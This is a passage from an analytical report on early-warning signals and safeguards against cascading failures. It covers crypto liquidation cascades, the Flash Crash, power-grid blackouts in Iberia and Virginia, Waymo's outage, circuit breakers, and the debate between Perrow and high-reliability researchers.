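*Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 30 July 2026) is the closest test of early warning in automated markets. It covers seven waves of forced liquidation in bitcoin perpetual futures on Binance between 2022 and 2025, including the record wave of October 2025. Binance publishes data on borrowing and order flow as well as prices, so Garcia Seuma could test which of these gives early warning.

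The analysis used the price at one-minute intervals and four other variables at five-minute intervals, including open interest and the buy/sell ratio, which compares purchases that accept an existing offer with sales that do so. A researcher must choose how much trend to remove, how long a window to use and how many days before the crash to examine. Garcia Seuma tried 39 combinations of these settings for every variable and counted how many gave a significant rise in correlation.

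| Cascade | Price | Open interest | Buy/sell ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022, collapse of the coin Luna | 67% | 38% | No data |
| November 2022, failure of the exchange FTX | 67% | 54% | 26% |
| August 2024, sell-off linked to loans in yen | 72% | 8% | 3% |
| December 2024 | 79% | 26% | 13% |
| February 2025, sudden tariff news | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| April 2025, tariffs on an expected date | 85% | 21% | 0% |
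| October 2025, sudden tariff news | 10% | 59% | 74% |

Garcia Seuma found no variable that gave a signal before every cascade. Before the October 2025 cascade, correlation rose in open interest, the buy/sell ratio and both measures of traders' positions, but not in the price, which suggested that warnings appear in measures of borrowing. The same analysis of August 2024 counts against this, because it found a signal in the price and almost none in open interest or the buy/sell ratio. Only the positions of the largest traders gave a signal in both events, and they gave none in February or April 2025.

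The price signal appeared in five events and was missing in the two that followed sudden news. Garcia Seuma suggests that the five developed over hours or days, which gave the price time to slow down, whereas the February and October 2025 events had no gradual approach to measure. This fits the theory well. If the two missing signals had fallen at random among the seven events, the chance of their matching the two labeled sudden would be 1 in 21. But the labels came after the results, and Garcia Seuma presents the division as a hypothesis to test on new cascades.

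A bigger weakness is that the study does not show how often the price signal appears before ordinary days. Diks and colleagues show how easily moving windows produce apparent trends. If the signal had a 50% chance of appearing before any given day, it would appear before at least five of seven events 23% of the time. The 39 settings add little independent evidence because they all use the same few days of data.

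Variance did not work as a general alarm. Before the cascades, it rose in both the price and traders' positions, regardless of which variable carried the other signal, and Garcia Seuma notes that some measure of variance is almost always rising in these markets.

The variance of the buy/sell ratio fell before all six cascades with data, whereas slowing down predicts a rise. Garcia Seuma interprets the fall as order flow becoming persistently one-sided. A placebo test repeated the calculation for 300 moments in ordinary markets, where the variance was about as likely to rise as to fall. In four of the six cascades, the fall was sharper than in 95% of the ordinary moments, and the other two were within the normal range. The combined probability of such a result by chance was about 5 in a million.

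That figure is approximate, because it treats the events as independent and the ordinary moments came from the same two-month periods as the crashes. It would still be small even after allowing for the roughly ten combinations of variable and signal that Garcia Seuma examined. The effect is probably real, but it would make a bad alarm. An alarm set at the 5% level would have caught four cascades, but if checked once a day from May 2022 to October 2025, it would also have sounded on roughly 60 ordinary days.

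The study covers only seven events, in one coin on one exchange. Binance no longer publishes detailed liquidation records, so the study had to use substitutes for liquidations, the quantity that matters most. Garcia Seuma reasonably concludes that these cascades may be large shocks hitting a market full of liquidation thresholds, rather than critical transitions.

### VPIN and the Flash Crash

VPIN (volume-synchronized probability of informed trading) is also based on one-sided order flow. Its inventors, David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara, say it gave warning of the Flash Crash. They reasoned that market makers lose money to traders who know more than they do. If nearly everyone is selling, market makers suspect that the sellers know something, and they may leave the market.

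To calculate VPIN, one divides trading into buckets that each contain the same number of contracts, typically a fiftieth of an average day's volume. VPIN is the average over the last 50 buckets of

|buying − selling|/(volume of the bucket).

If traders who want to trade immediately buy 700 contracts and sell 300 in a bucket of 1,000, that bucket contributes 0.4 to the average that makes up VPIN. Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN for the E-mini reached record levels before the crash of 6 May 2010, and suggested that regulators and market makers could use it as a warning.

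Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). They found that VPIN reached its record high only after the crash. They also found that it predicted price swings poorly, and that what predictive power it had came mainly from its mechanical link to trading intensity.

Much of the argument is about how to tell buying from selling. To calculate VPIN, Easley and colleagues estimated the split from price changes. In one version, if the price falls by two standard deviations while 1,000 contracts trade, the formula classifies about 23 as bought and 977 as sold, though the real split might be 450 and 550. VPIN calculated this way rises whenever prices move sharply, even if the orders are nearly balanced. It behaved in the opposite way when Andersen and Bondarenko used exchange records that identify the two sides almost perfectly.

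Easley and colleagues rejected the criticism in a published reply. But Andersen and Bondarenko have the better case, because a warning measure has to add information beyond volume and recent price swings, which anyone can observe. Garcia Seuma's result avoids the trade classification problem because Binance publishes which side started each trade.

### Power grids

Power grids suit the theory better than markets do. Engineers know the equations, changes in demand constantly cause small disturbances, and some instabilities develop gradually as load increases.

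Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth (2012), in *Predicting Critical Transitions From Time Series Synchrophasor Data*, looked for slowing down in two simulated grids and one real blackout. Their method needs readings from only one sensor, taken 30 times a second and analysed over a two-minute window. In a simulated grid with three generators, they raised demand by 21% to 27% a minute until the grid failed. They used 100 such runs to fit a formula that estimates the time left before failure. When they tried it on 20 more runs, its estimates were good, especially close to failure.

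The real case was the blackout of 10 August 1996, which split the grid of western North America into five parts and cut off power to 7.5 million customers. The researchers scanned about ten minutes of frequency readings from printed charts. Variance and correlation both rose before the breakup, and they say the method would have predicted it three minutes ahead.

This result is promising, but it comes from a single blackout. All 120 simulated runs ended in failure, so the test could show whether the formula's timing was right but not how often it would give false alarms on a healthy grid. Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that a working alarm would need to be calibrated on data from normal operation.

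Later work suggests that the choice of measurement matters. Ghanavati, Hines and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions*, derived the signals mathematically for three small grid models. Some signs appeared only when the grid was very close to failure, but voltage variance was consistently a good warning of voltage collapse. *Critical slowing-down as indicator of approach to the loss of stability* (2013) cautions that similar patterns of correlation can appear in a grid that has not begun to slow down. *Identifying System-Wide Early Warning Signs of Instability in Stochastic Power Systems* (2016) proposes using a model of the network to decide how to combine readings from many sensors, which is less simple than the original method.

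A correct warning about one instability can also distract operators from another. Poorly damped oscillations gave such a warning before the 2025 blackout in Spain. Operators connected 11 lines to improve the damping, but this worsened the overvoltage, as *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) points out.

The speed of a collapse also limits early warning. *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability* (2026) estimates that the Iberian grid went from a secure state to collapse in about 78 seconds, so a two-minute window would have been longer than the event. Even three minutes' notice, as in 1996, is enough to switch equipment but not to start a power plant.

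### Studying only the systems that collapsed

Most of this research starts with a known disaster and looks back for warning signs. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings explained how this can mislead. They simulated systems whose stability never changed but which occasionally collapsed by chance. When they kept only the runs that collapsed, the data before the collapse tended to show the usual warning signs.

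A stable system collapses by chance only after an unusual series of pushes in the same direction. Those pushes make the last stretch of data before the collapse look more variable and more correlated. These signs are real features of the data, but they do not mean that the system was becoming less stable, and they would not have helped predict the collapse.

A signal that came before every known crash may also have come before thousands of quiet days. Treating it as a reliable warning just because it preceded every crash would be like the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence if a suspect is guilty with the probability of guilt given the evidence. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* discusses a court case in which the evidence was about 250 times as likely if the suspect was guilty. If any of 1,000 people could have committed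 the crime, and nothing else singles out the suspect, the odds are still about four to one against guilt.

The remedy is to run the same analysis on periods without a failure. Guttal and colleagues did this in their search of 115 years of data, and Garcia Seuma did it for the buy/sell ratio, but the 1996 blackout study did not.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if the event is rare enough. Suppose that crashes happen on 5 days in 10,000, and that a detector catches 80% of them and sounds on 5% of ordinary days. It gives 4 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so under 1% of its alarms are correct. Catching every crash would raise this only to about 1%. Reducing false alarms matters much more:

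| Ordinary days with an alarm | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 100 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 29% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 80% |

Nobody could show from experience that a detector belongs in the bottom row, because 10,000 trading days, at 250 a year, is 40 years. Markets change too much in that time for the early results to still be relevant.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. In the first row, the chance of a crash that day is 0.8% after an alarm, 16 times the average of 0.05%. A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a $200 million loss is therefore worth taking after an alarm, when the expected saving is $1.6 million, but not on an average day, when it is $100,000. A firm might reasonably cut its borrowing a little after such an alarm, but an exchange could not halt trading 500 times to catch four crashes.

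For this reason, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review of the methods, recommends that researchers report a probability of transition instead of declaring a signal present or absent. The user can then weigh the consequences of acting against those of waiting.

### Detectors that learn

Machine learning can use more of the information in the data than variance and correlation capture. In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (2021), Thomas Bury and colleagues trained a neural network on a very large number of simulated systems, some of which were approaching one of three types of instability. Given a new series of readings, the network estimates the probability of each type and of no transition. It did better than the standard signals on several models and on some real records, including records of the ancient climate.

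Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues trained a network, EWSNet, only on simulations and reported that it reliably predicted real shifts in climate and animal populations (*Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions in complex natural systems*, 2022). Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues extended the approach to changes that spread through space (*Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems*, 2023). Zhuge, Li and Chen designed a detector for irregularly timed readings, which the standard methods cannot handle (*Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, 2025). *Echoes Before Collapse* (2025) describes a detector trained to recognize flickering, in which a system jumps back and forth between two states before settling in the new one.

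Further tests have been less encouraging. Fabian Dablander, working with Bury, showed that the 2021 network's output depends on how the user prepares the data. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested old and new methods on plankton records from lakes around the world. Most indicators did no better than chance, and EWSNet performed poorly. This result is especially credible because three of the researchers had helped develop EWSNet. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings of honey bee colony collapse* (November 2026) is another field test with a negative result.

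A learned detector also works reliably only under conditions like those it was trained on. Its training examples were systems that lose stability smoothly, whereas a power grid is full of relays with fixed limits. The detector could therefore be confidently wrong about the event it was built to predict. Developers could instead train a detector on simulated relay cascades or liquidations, but they would need to know the thresholds, and with those they could calculate much of the danger directly.

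### Measuring fragility without a history

Such calculations need only a snapshot of the system. They estimate how much harm a shock would do, but they do not predict when one will come. Three are especially relevant to automated agents.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | Forced sales caused by a 1% fall, divided by the sales that would lower the price by 1% | $40 million/$80 million = 0.5 |
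| Shared settings | Capacity that would disconnect at one threshold, divided by the reserve | 9 GW/3 GW = 3 |
| Spare capacity | Distance to the limit, divided by the speed of approach | 17 kV/0.9 kV per second = 19 seconds |

If buyers leave this hypothetical market and $30 million of sales is enough to lower the price by 1%, *g* rises from 0.5 to 1.33. The borrowing measure estimates *g*. Garcia Seuma proposes such a measure, based on how many liquidation thresholds are close to the current price and how far the resulting sales would move it. Total borrowing is a cruder substitute because it does not show where the thresholds are. Neither includes positions on other exchanges or funds not known to hold the same assets.

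The figures for shared settings come from the German solar plants. The calculation requires a record of the settings, which is hard to get for small generators and rooftop panels that operators cannot monitor.

Spare capacity is the easiest of the three to monitor continuously, but operators also need to know how fast the system is approaching its limit. *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability* gives figures for Spanish voltage, which started at about 418 kV and rose by about 0.9 kV a second toward 435 kV. At that rate, it would take about 19 seconds to reach 435 kV. At a tenth of the rate, operators would have had more than three minutes. For a shared pool of workers like Waymo's, the equivalent measure is the number of free workers. That number falls before a queue forms, whereas an alert about a surge in requests may come too late.

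Early warning also depends on monitoring the right limit. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) compares several ways of assessing a grid and notes that a common one, the loadability margin, does not check the voltage at protection relays. That margin measures how much more demand a grid can carry, so it can be large on a day when the danger is too little load and too much voltage. Checking voltage against the official limit can also miss the danger. The relay on the transformer near Granada acted while the main grid's voltage was well below that limit.

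Researchers have formally tested fragility measures as predictors less than they have tested warning signals. Fragility measures also give false alarms in a sense, because a fragile system can run for years without failing. The cost of acting on such an alarm depends on the remedy. Changing the threshold on a solar inverter is a one-time expense, and the change stays useful whether or not a shock arrives. Holding less debt or more reserve costs money every day, and a firm that does so alone may lose business to its rivals.

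## What the cases share, where they differ and which safeguards helped

The table compares the six cases. Times run from the event that first triggered the agents to the worst point. For the Flash Crash, the worst point is the low in the futures market, although some shares kept falling for longer.

| Case | What left its range | What the agents shared | Path of coupling | Time to worst point | Agents' fallbacks | What stopped it |
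|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge funds, 2007 | Daily losses, compared with recent years | Similar holdings | Share prices | 4 trading days | Harmed: selling to cut risk | Selling ended, buyers returned |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Number of buy orders | Programs that paused after sharp price moves | Prices, arbitrage between markets | 13 minutes | Harmed: buyers withdrew | Probably the exchange's five-second pause |
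| Cryptocurrency, 2025 | Number of buy orders | Borrowed bets on rising prices | Prices, collateral values | 30 minutes | Harmed: forced sales | No single safeguard |
| Iberia, 2025 | Voltage | Fixed power factor, similar voltage limits | Voltage | 33 seconds | Harmed: plants disconnected | Nothing in Iberia; relays protected the rest of Europe |
| Virginia, 2026 | Sudden loss of demand | Similar backup settings | Voltage | 91 seconds | Protected computers, strained the grid | Neighboring grids, voltage control |
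| Waymo, 2025 | Requests for remote help | One procedure, one pool of workers | Queue for help, blocked streets | 6 to 8 hours | Harmed: cars waited in the road | Waymo suspended service |

Of the six triggers, only the tariff threat and the San Francisco power cut would have made the news by themselves. The other four were a portfolio sale, a large futures sale, modest cuts in solar and wind output, and a broken power line. This division is rough, even among cryptocurrency crashes. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) notes that the cascade of April 2025 also followed tariff news, but its price data looked like those of cascades that had built up inside the market.

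Waymo's cars were the only modern learned agents in these cases, and they stopped because of a fixed procedure for requesting help. None of the cases therefore involved learned models failing together because they misjudged an unfamiliar situation.

Only the Iberian grid collapsed completely. It failed in 33 seconds and took up to 16 hours to restore, whereas the E-mini recovered within 23 minutes of its low. A falling price eventually attracts buyers, but a rising voltage disconnects more equipment and prompts nothing that would lower it.

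In every case the agents' own fallbacks added to the disturbance, and most of the safeguards that helped acted on a whole market, grid or fleet. The fallbacks were not necessarily mistakes, because they kept the computers running at the data centers in Virginia, and nobody records the many days when a fallback protects one agent without disturbing others.

### Pauses

The E-mini's five-second pause is the best evidence in the six cases for stopping a market, while the best evidence against doing so comes from China. The CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, lost 45% in three months of 2015, and regulators responded with a market-wide circuit breaker that took effect on 1 January 2016. A move of 5% from the previous close stopped trading for 15 minutes, and 7% stopped it for the rest of the day.

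According to Jian, Zhu and colleagues in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, the index reached the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. on 4 January, the first trading day, and the 7% limit at 1:33, about six minutes after trading had resumed. The paper gives 9:42 and 9:58 a.m. for 7 January, with only about a minute of trading in between. Regulators suspended the rule from the next day. By then prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that a spokesman for the Chinese regulator denied that the rule was the main reason for the slump but conceded that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect".

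Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, had explained how this could happen. Suppose a 7% fall in the index closes the market until the next day. The index is already down 6%, and 20 funds each plan to sell $10 million of shares over the afternoon. Spread over several hours, the sales would hardly move the index, but selling all $200 million at once would lower it by another percentage point. Each fund has a reason to sell before the others do, and their combined sales trigger the closure. Researchers call this the magnet effect.

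Jian and colleagues used second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures to test how the market behaved as the index approached a limit that would halt trading. The futures were no more likely to fall than before and ordinary volatility stayed about the same, but sudden jumps became more likely. More traders wanted to trade immediately, while the supply of waiting orders hardly changed. In an earlier period without the rule, the index also moved far enough to have triggered a halt, but its distance from where the limit would have been had no significant effect on jumps. That comparison is the strongest part of the study, though the rule lasted only four trading days.

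*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) gives a second reason to sell early. Shareholders cannot trade on news during a halt, so shares become less attractive as one approaches, and the price has to fall further to find buyers. In E-mini data from 2013 to 2020, volatility and trading volume rose as the market neared the American threshold for a halt. By itself this pattern is weaker evidence than the Chinese comparison, because turbulent markets are more likely to approach a threshold anyway.

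Studies disagree about whether the four American trading halts of March 2020 calmed the market. The exchanges' own review, the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), concluded that they did, and without doing harm. The SEC agreed in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) that the halts did no harm, but found the evidence of calming inconclusive. WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders held back just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more volatility immediately after trading resumed, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen most. None of this tests the magnet effect well. On 16 March the index hit the limit one second after the market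 opened, which left no time for a rush during regular trading.

China's rule had 2 percentage points between the first halt and closure for the day, while the American rule has 13, from 7% to 20%, with another 15-minute halt at 13%. These differences probably matter. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Chen recommends setting thresholds according to how much a market normally moves, and looking for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* similarly finds, in theory, that a halt triggered by volatility has a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by price.

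A loose threshold can miss a crash. On 6 May 2010 the market fell 9%, but trading would have halted only after a 10% fall. After 2:30 p.m. even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, and the worst of the crash came at 2:45. The price bands later introduced for single shares cover such cases better. If traders could see an AI kill switch coming, it would have to avoid the problem with China's rule, under which traders rushed to sell before the halt.

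### Diversity and shared standards

In the shared-cause model, about 90 of 100 agents with one design fail together on one day in 1,000. If half of the agents instead use a second design with equally rare but independent bad days, about 45 agents fail together once every 500 days, and about 90 only once in a million days. Diversity therefore almost eliminates collapses in a system that can cope with losing 60 agents, but makes them twice as common in one that can cope with losing only 30.

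That calculation assumes the two designs fail independently, which there are good reasons to doubt. The hedge funds of 2007 had written their own code but studied the same data. Virginia's data centers had several types of backup equipment, but their owners had added similar dip counters to them. Language models from rival companies often give the same wrong answers. A buyer who pays for a second supplier, along with the extra testing, training and spare parts, may get much less protection than two independent designs would provide.

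Backup copies of the same part protect even less. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger. The joint that failed had two rubber seals, and when the first gave way, so did the second. Having a backup had also made managers more confident about launching in cold weather.

Varying the settings is cheaper than varying the designs. Suppose a grid has 10,000 MW of solar plants that all disconnect at 440 kV. If the voltage reaches 441 kV, the grid loses all of them. If their limits are instead spread evenly from 440 to 460 kV, it loses 500 MW at first. If that loss raises the voltage by another 0.5 kV, another 250 MW disconnects, and so on. The feedback *g* is 0.5, so each loss is half the previous one and the cascade dies out after a total of 1,000 MW.

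A ride-through standard is compatible with this variety because it sets a minimum. For example, every plant must stay connected up to 440 kV but doesn't have to disconnect at that voltage. The minimum becomes a shared trip point if every owner sets the relay exactly there, which is tempting because it gives the equipment the most protection the rules allow. A better standard would also require owners to spread their limits above the minimum. Varying the limits below it only does harm, as overly sensitive relays did in Spain.

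Safeguards for a whole market, by contrast, usually work better if they are the same everywhere, because otherwise trading moves to whichever venue is still open. In 2019, while preparing a joint test, American exchanges found that their plans for reopening after a halt that lasts until the next day differed, and they agreed on one procedure. CME also raised its overnight limit for stock index futures from 5% to 7% to match the threshold for shares.

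### Spare capacity and separation

Air traffic control is loosely coupled by design. Controllers divide the airspace into sectors, limit how aircraft pass from one to the next, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Leveson and colleagues argue that this loose coupling is why the system is so safe. It also uses airspace inefficiently. They add that the system had hardly changed in 30 years because nobody had managed to introduce new technology safely, and that this had limited its capacity.

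Cryptocurrency exchanges have often done the opposite. Under unified margin, all of a trader's positions share one pool of collateral, so profits on one can cover losses on another. FTI Consulting points out that in a crash, this exposes the whole portfolio to losses on its weakest assets. Suppose a trader has $1,000 of collateral for each of three positions, and one of them loses $2,500. With separate collateral, the exchange closes that position and the trader loses $1,000. With a shared pool, only $500 is left to support the other two, and the exchange may close them as well. Separate collateral would have contained some of the forced sales of October 2025, but traders would have needed more capital in normal conditions.

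Separation also cuts off outside help. When relays cut the lines between Spain and France, they protected the rest of Europe but removed Iberia's last outside support. In Virginia, by contrast, the connections helped by carrying surplus power to neighboring grids. Separation is most useful when it happens only under stress and each part can operate on its own, which Iberia could not.

A simpler drawback of spare capacity is that the people who pay for it often receive only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a reserve costs its owner $1 million a year and prevents a failure that would otherwise happen once in 20 years and cost the owner $5 million and everyone else $50 million. The reserve saves the owner an average of $250,000 a year, so it is a bad investment for the owner, even though it saves society as a whole $2.75 million a year.

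Extra remote workers would have cost Waymo money every day, while much of the harm on 20 December fell on the city. SFMTA, San Francisco's transportation agency, cites three events in which robotaxis directly affected the fire department's response. Harm that falls on others is a standard argument for regulation, or for making companies pay for the delays they cause.

Adding capacity is not always the best remedy. Waymo's blackout setting, for example, reduces the need for more workers. Leveson and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to improve safety, behind removing the hazard, simplifying the system and decoupling its parts.

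### Testing the group

NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander although every part worked as specified. As engineers expected, the legs produced a brief signal when they unfolded during the descent. The software treated the signal as a landing and switched off the engines. Leveson and colleagues use the accident to argue that safety is a property of the whole system rather than of its components. Virginia's reclosing controls and dip counters would also have passed any test run on them separately.

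A financial example shows how much testing members individually can miss. Suppose a regulator asks 20 funds what they would do if a share price fell by 10%. Each would sell $50 million, which it could easily do alone, so each passes. But together they would sell $1 billion. If every $200 million of sales lowers the price by 1% of its starting level, the price falls by another 5%, which prompts further sales. If each fall keeps causing another half its size (*g* = 0.5), the total fall is 20%, twice what any of the funds prepared for. Whoever tests the group has to add up the responses, work out how they change conditions, and ask every member again.

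Of the six cases, American exchanges have the most regular joint tests. The data systems that serve them run tests of a market-wide halt four times a year, and each exchange must join at least two. The SEC made the halt rule permanent in 2022 only after the New York Stock Exchange had agreed to take part in every industry-wide test. The tests mainly check that firms receive the message to stop and can send orders afterwards. They cannot show whether traders would rush to sell as a halt approached. The mechanics worked well in March 2020, when trading stopped on time in more than 9,000 securities, although exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 options trades that came through after the halts.

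Grid operators test for the loss of one element at a time under the N-1 rule. After the first event in Virginia, NERC advised them to study how much demand a single fault could remove. Such a study is a form of group test, but the advice was not binding, and two losses of similar or larger size followed. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should demand proof that robotaxi companies could handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The Bank of England's simulations of AI traders are a step toward group testing in finance, but they are research, not yet a test that firms have to pass.

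### Whether such accidents are unavoidable

Perrow thought accidents were inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, so he would expect all these safeguards to fail eventually. He held that extra safety devices can even make matters worse by adding complexity. He wrote of Three Mile Island that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

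Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which had all avoided catastrophe for years despite obvious dangers. Roberts suggested calling an organization "high-reliability" if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and didn't. The researchers credited deep technical knowledge, constant attention to small faults, backups for both people and equipment, and the freedom of front-line staff to act in a crisis.

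The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons and favored Perrow's more. He found a long series of alarming near-misses. Leveson and colleagues note that these could show either that the country was lucky or that its safeguards worked well. It would help to know how many safeguards were left each time, because a near-miss stopped by the last one supports Perrow much more strongly than one stopped with four to spare.

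Leveson and colleagues criticize both sides. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining, which he classed as more loosely coupled, is dangerous. Mining is weaker evidence against Perrow's theory than it seems, because the theory concerns accidents in which several failures interact, and a mine can kill people in much simpler ways. Perrow also admitted that he might have judged some systems' complexity partly by how often they failed, which is a serious problem because it would make the theory circular.

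The Berkeley researchers picked organizations for their good records, so their work doesn't prove that the practices they observed caused those records. Those organizations also had unusual advantages. Their technology changed slowly, and they could often put safety first. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather, but most companies have to keep producing. Leveson and colleagues add that several of these systems were not tightly coupled.

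Whether a front-line decision is safe can depend on the surrounding traffic. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing, which is almost always safe because there is little other traffic. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The fallbacks in the six cases have the same weakness. One data center can switch to its batteries safely, but it can be dangerous when 60 do so together.

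The six cases give Perrow some support. ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the Iberian blackout to many interacting factors, and in Virginia devices that were working correctly together caused a record loss of demand. But the cases do not show that the accidents were inevitable. Nearly all depended on settings that someone could have changed, and Germany changed its solar switches before they caused a blackout. Perrow could reply that another accident will happen for a different reason. His claim is hard to test because no single repair can refute that reply.

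High-reliability researchers can point to missed warnings. The line that failed in Virginia in 2026 reclosed on almost the same schedule as the one in 2024, and an organization preoccupied with small failures would probably have changed that schedule. Koopman called the Waymo stoppages an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). But these researchers studied single organizations with a clear chain of command. Hedge funds, solar plants and data centers have many owners, each of whom might be careful and still not know the others' settings. Leveson and colleagues' emphasis on the design of the whole system fits these cases best, although in most of them nobody had the authority to redesign it.

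Neither side can estimate a failure rate from these cases, because all six were selected because they failed. The agents had something in common in every case, but that may be equally true of groups that never failed. Suppose 1,000 groups share settings and 100 do not, and 1% of each kind fail. Ten of the eleven failures will involve shared settings, even though sharing made no difference to the risk. The argument that shared settings are dangerous therefore rests on the mechanism and the measured sequence of events, not on the number of cases.

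Calculating a failure rate would also require records of the shocks that caused no failure. NERC has advised grid operators to watch for losses of demand whenever a fault occurs, which would show how many faults cause no trouble. American exchanges must now review the trading-halt rule whenever the market falls by 5%, even if no halt follows.
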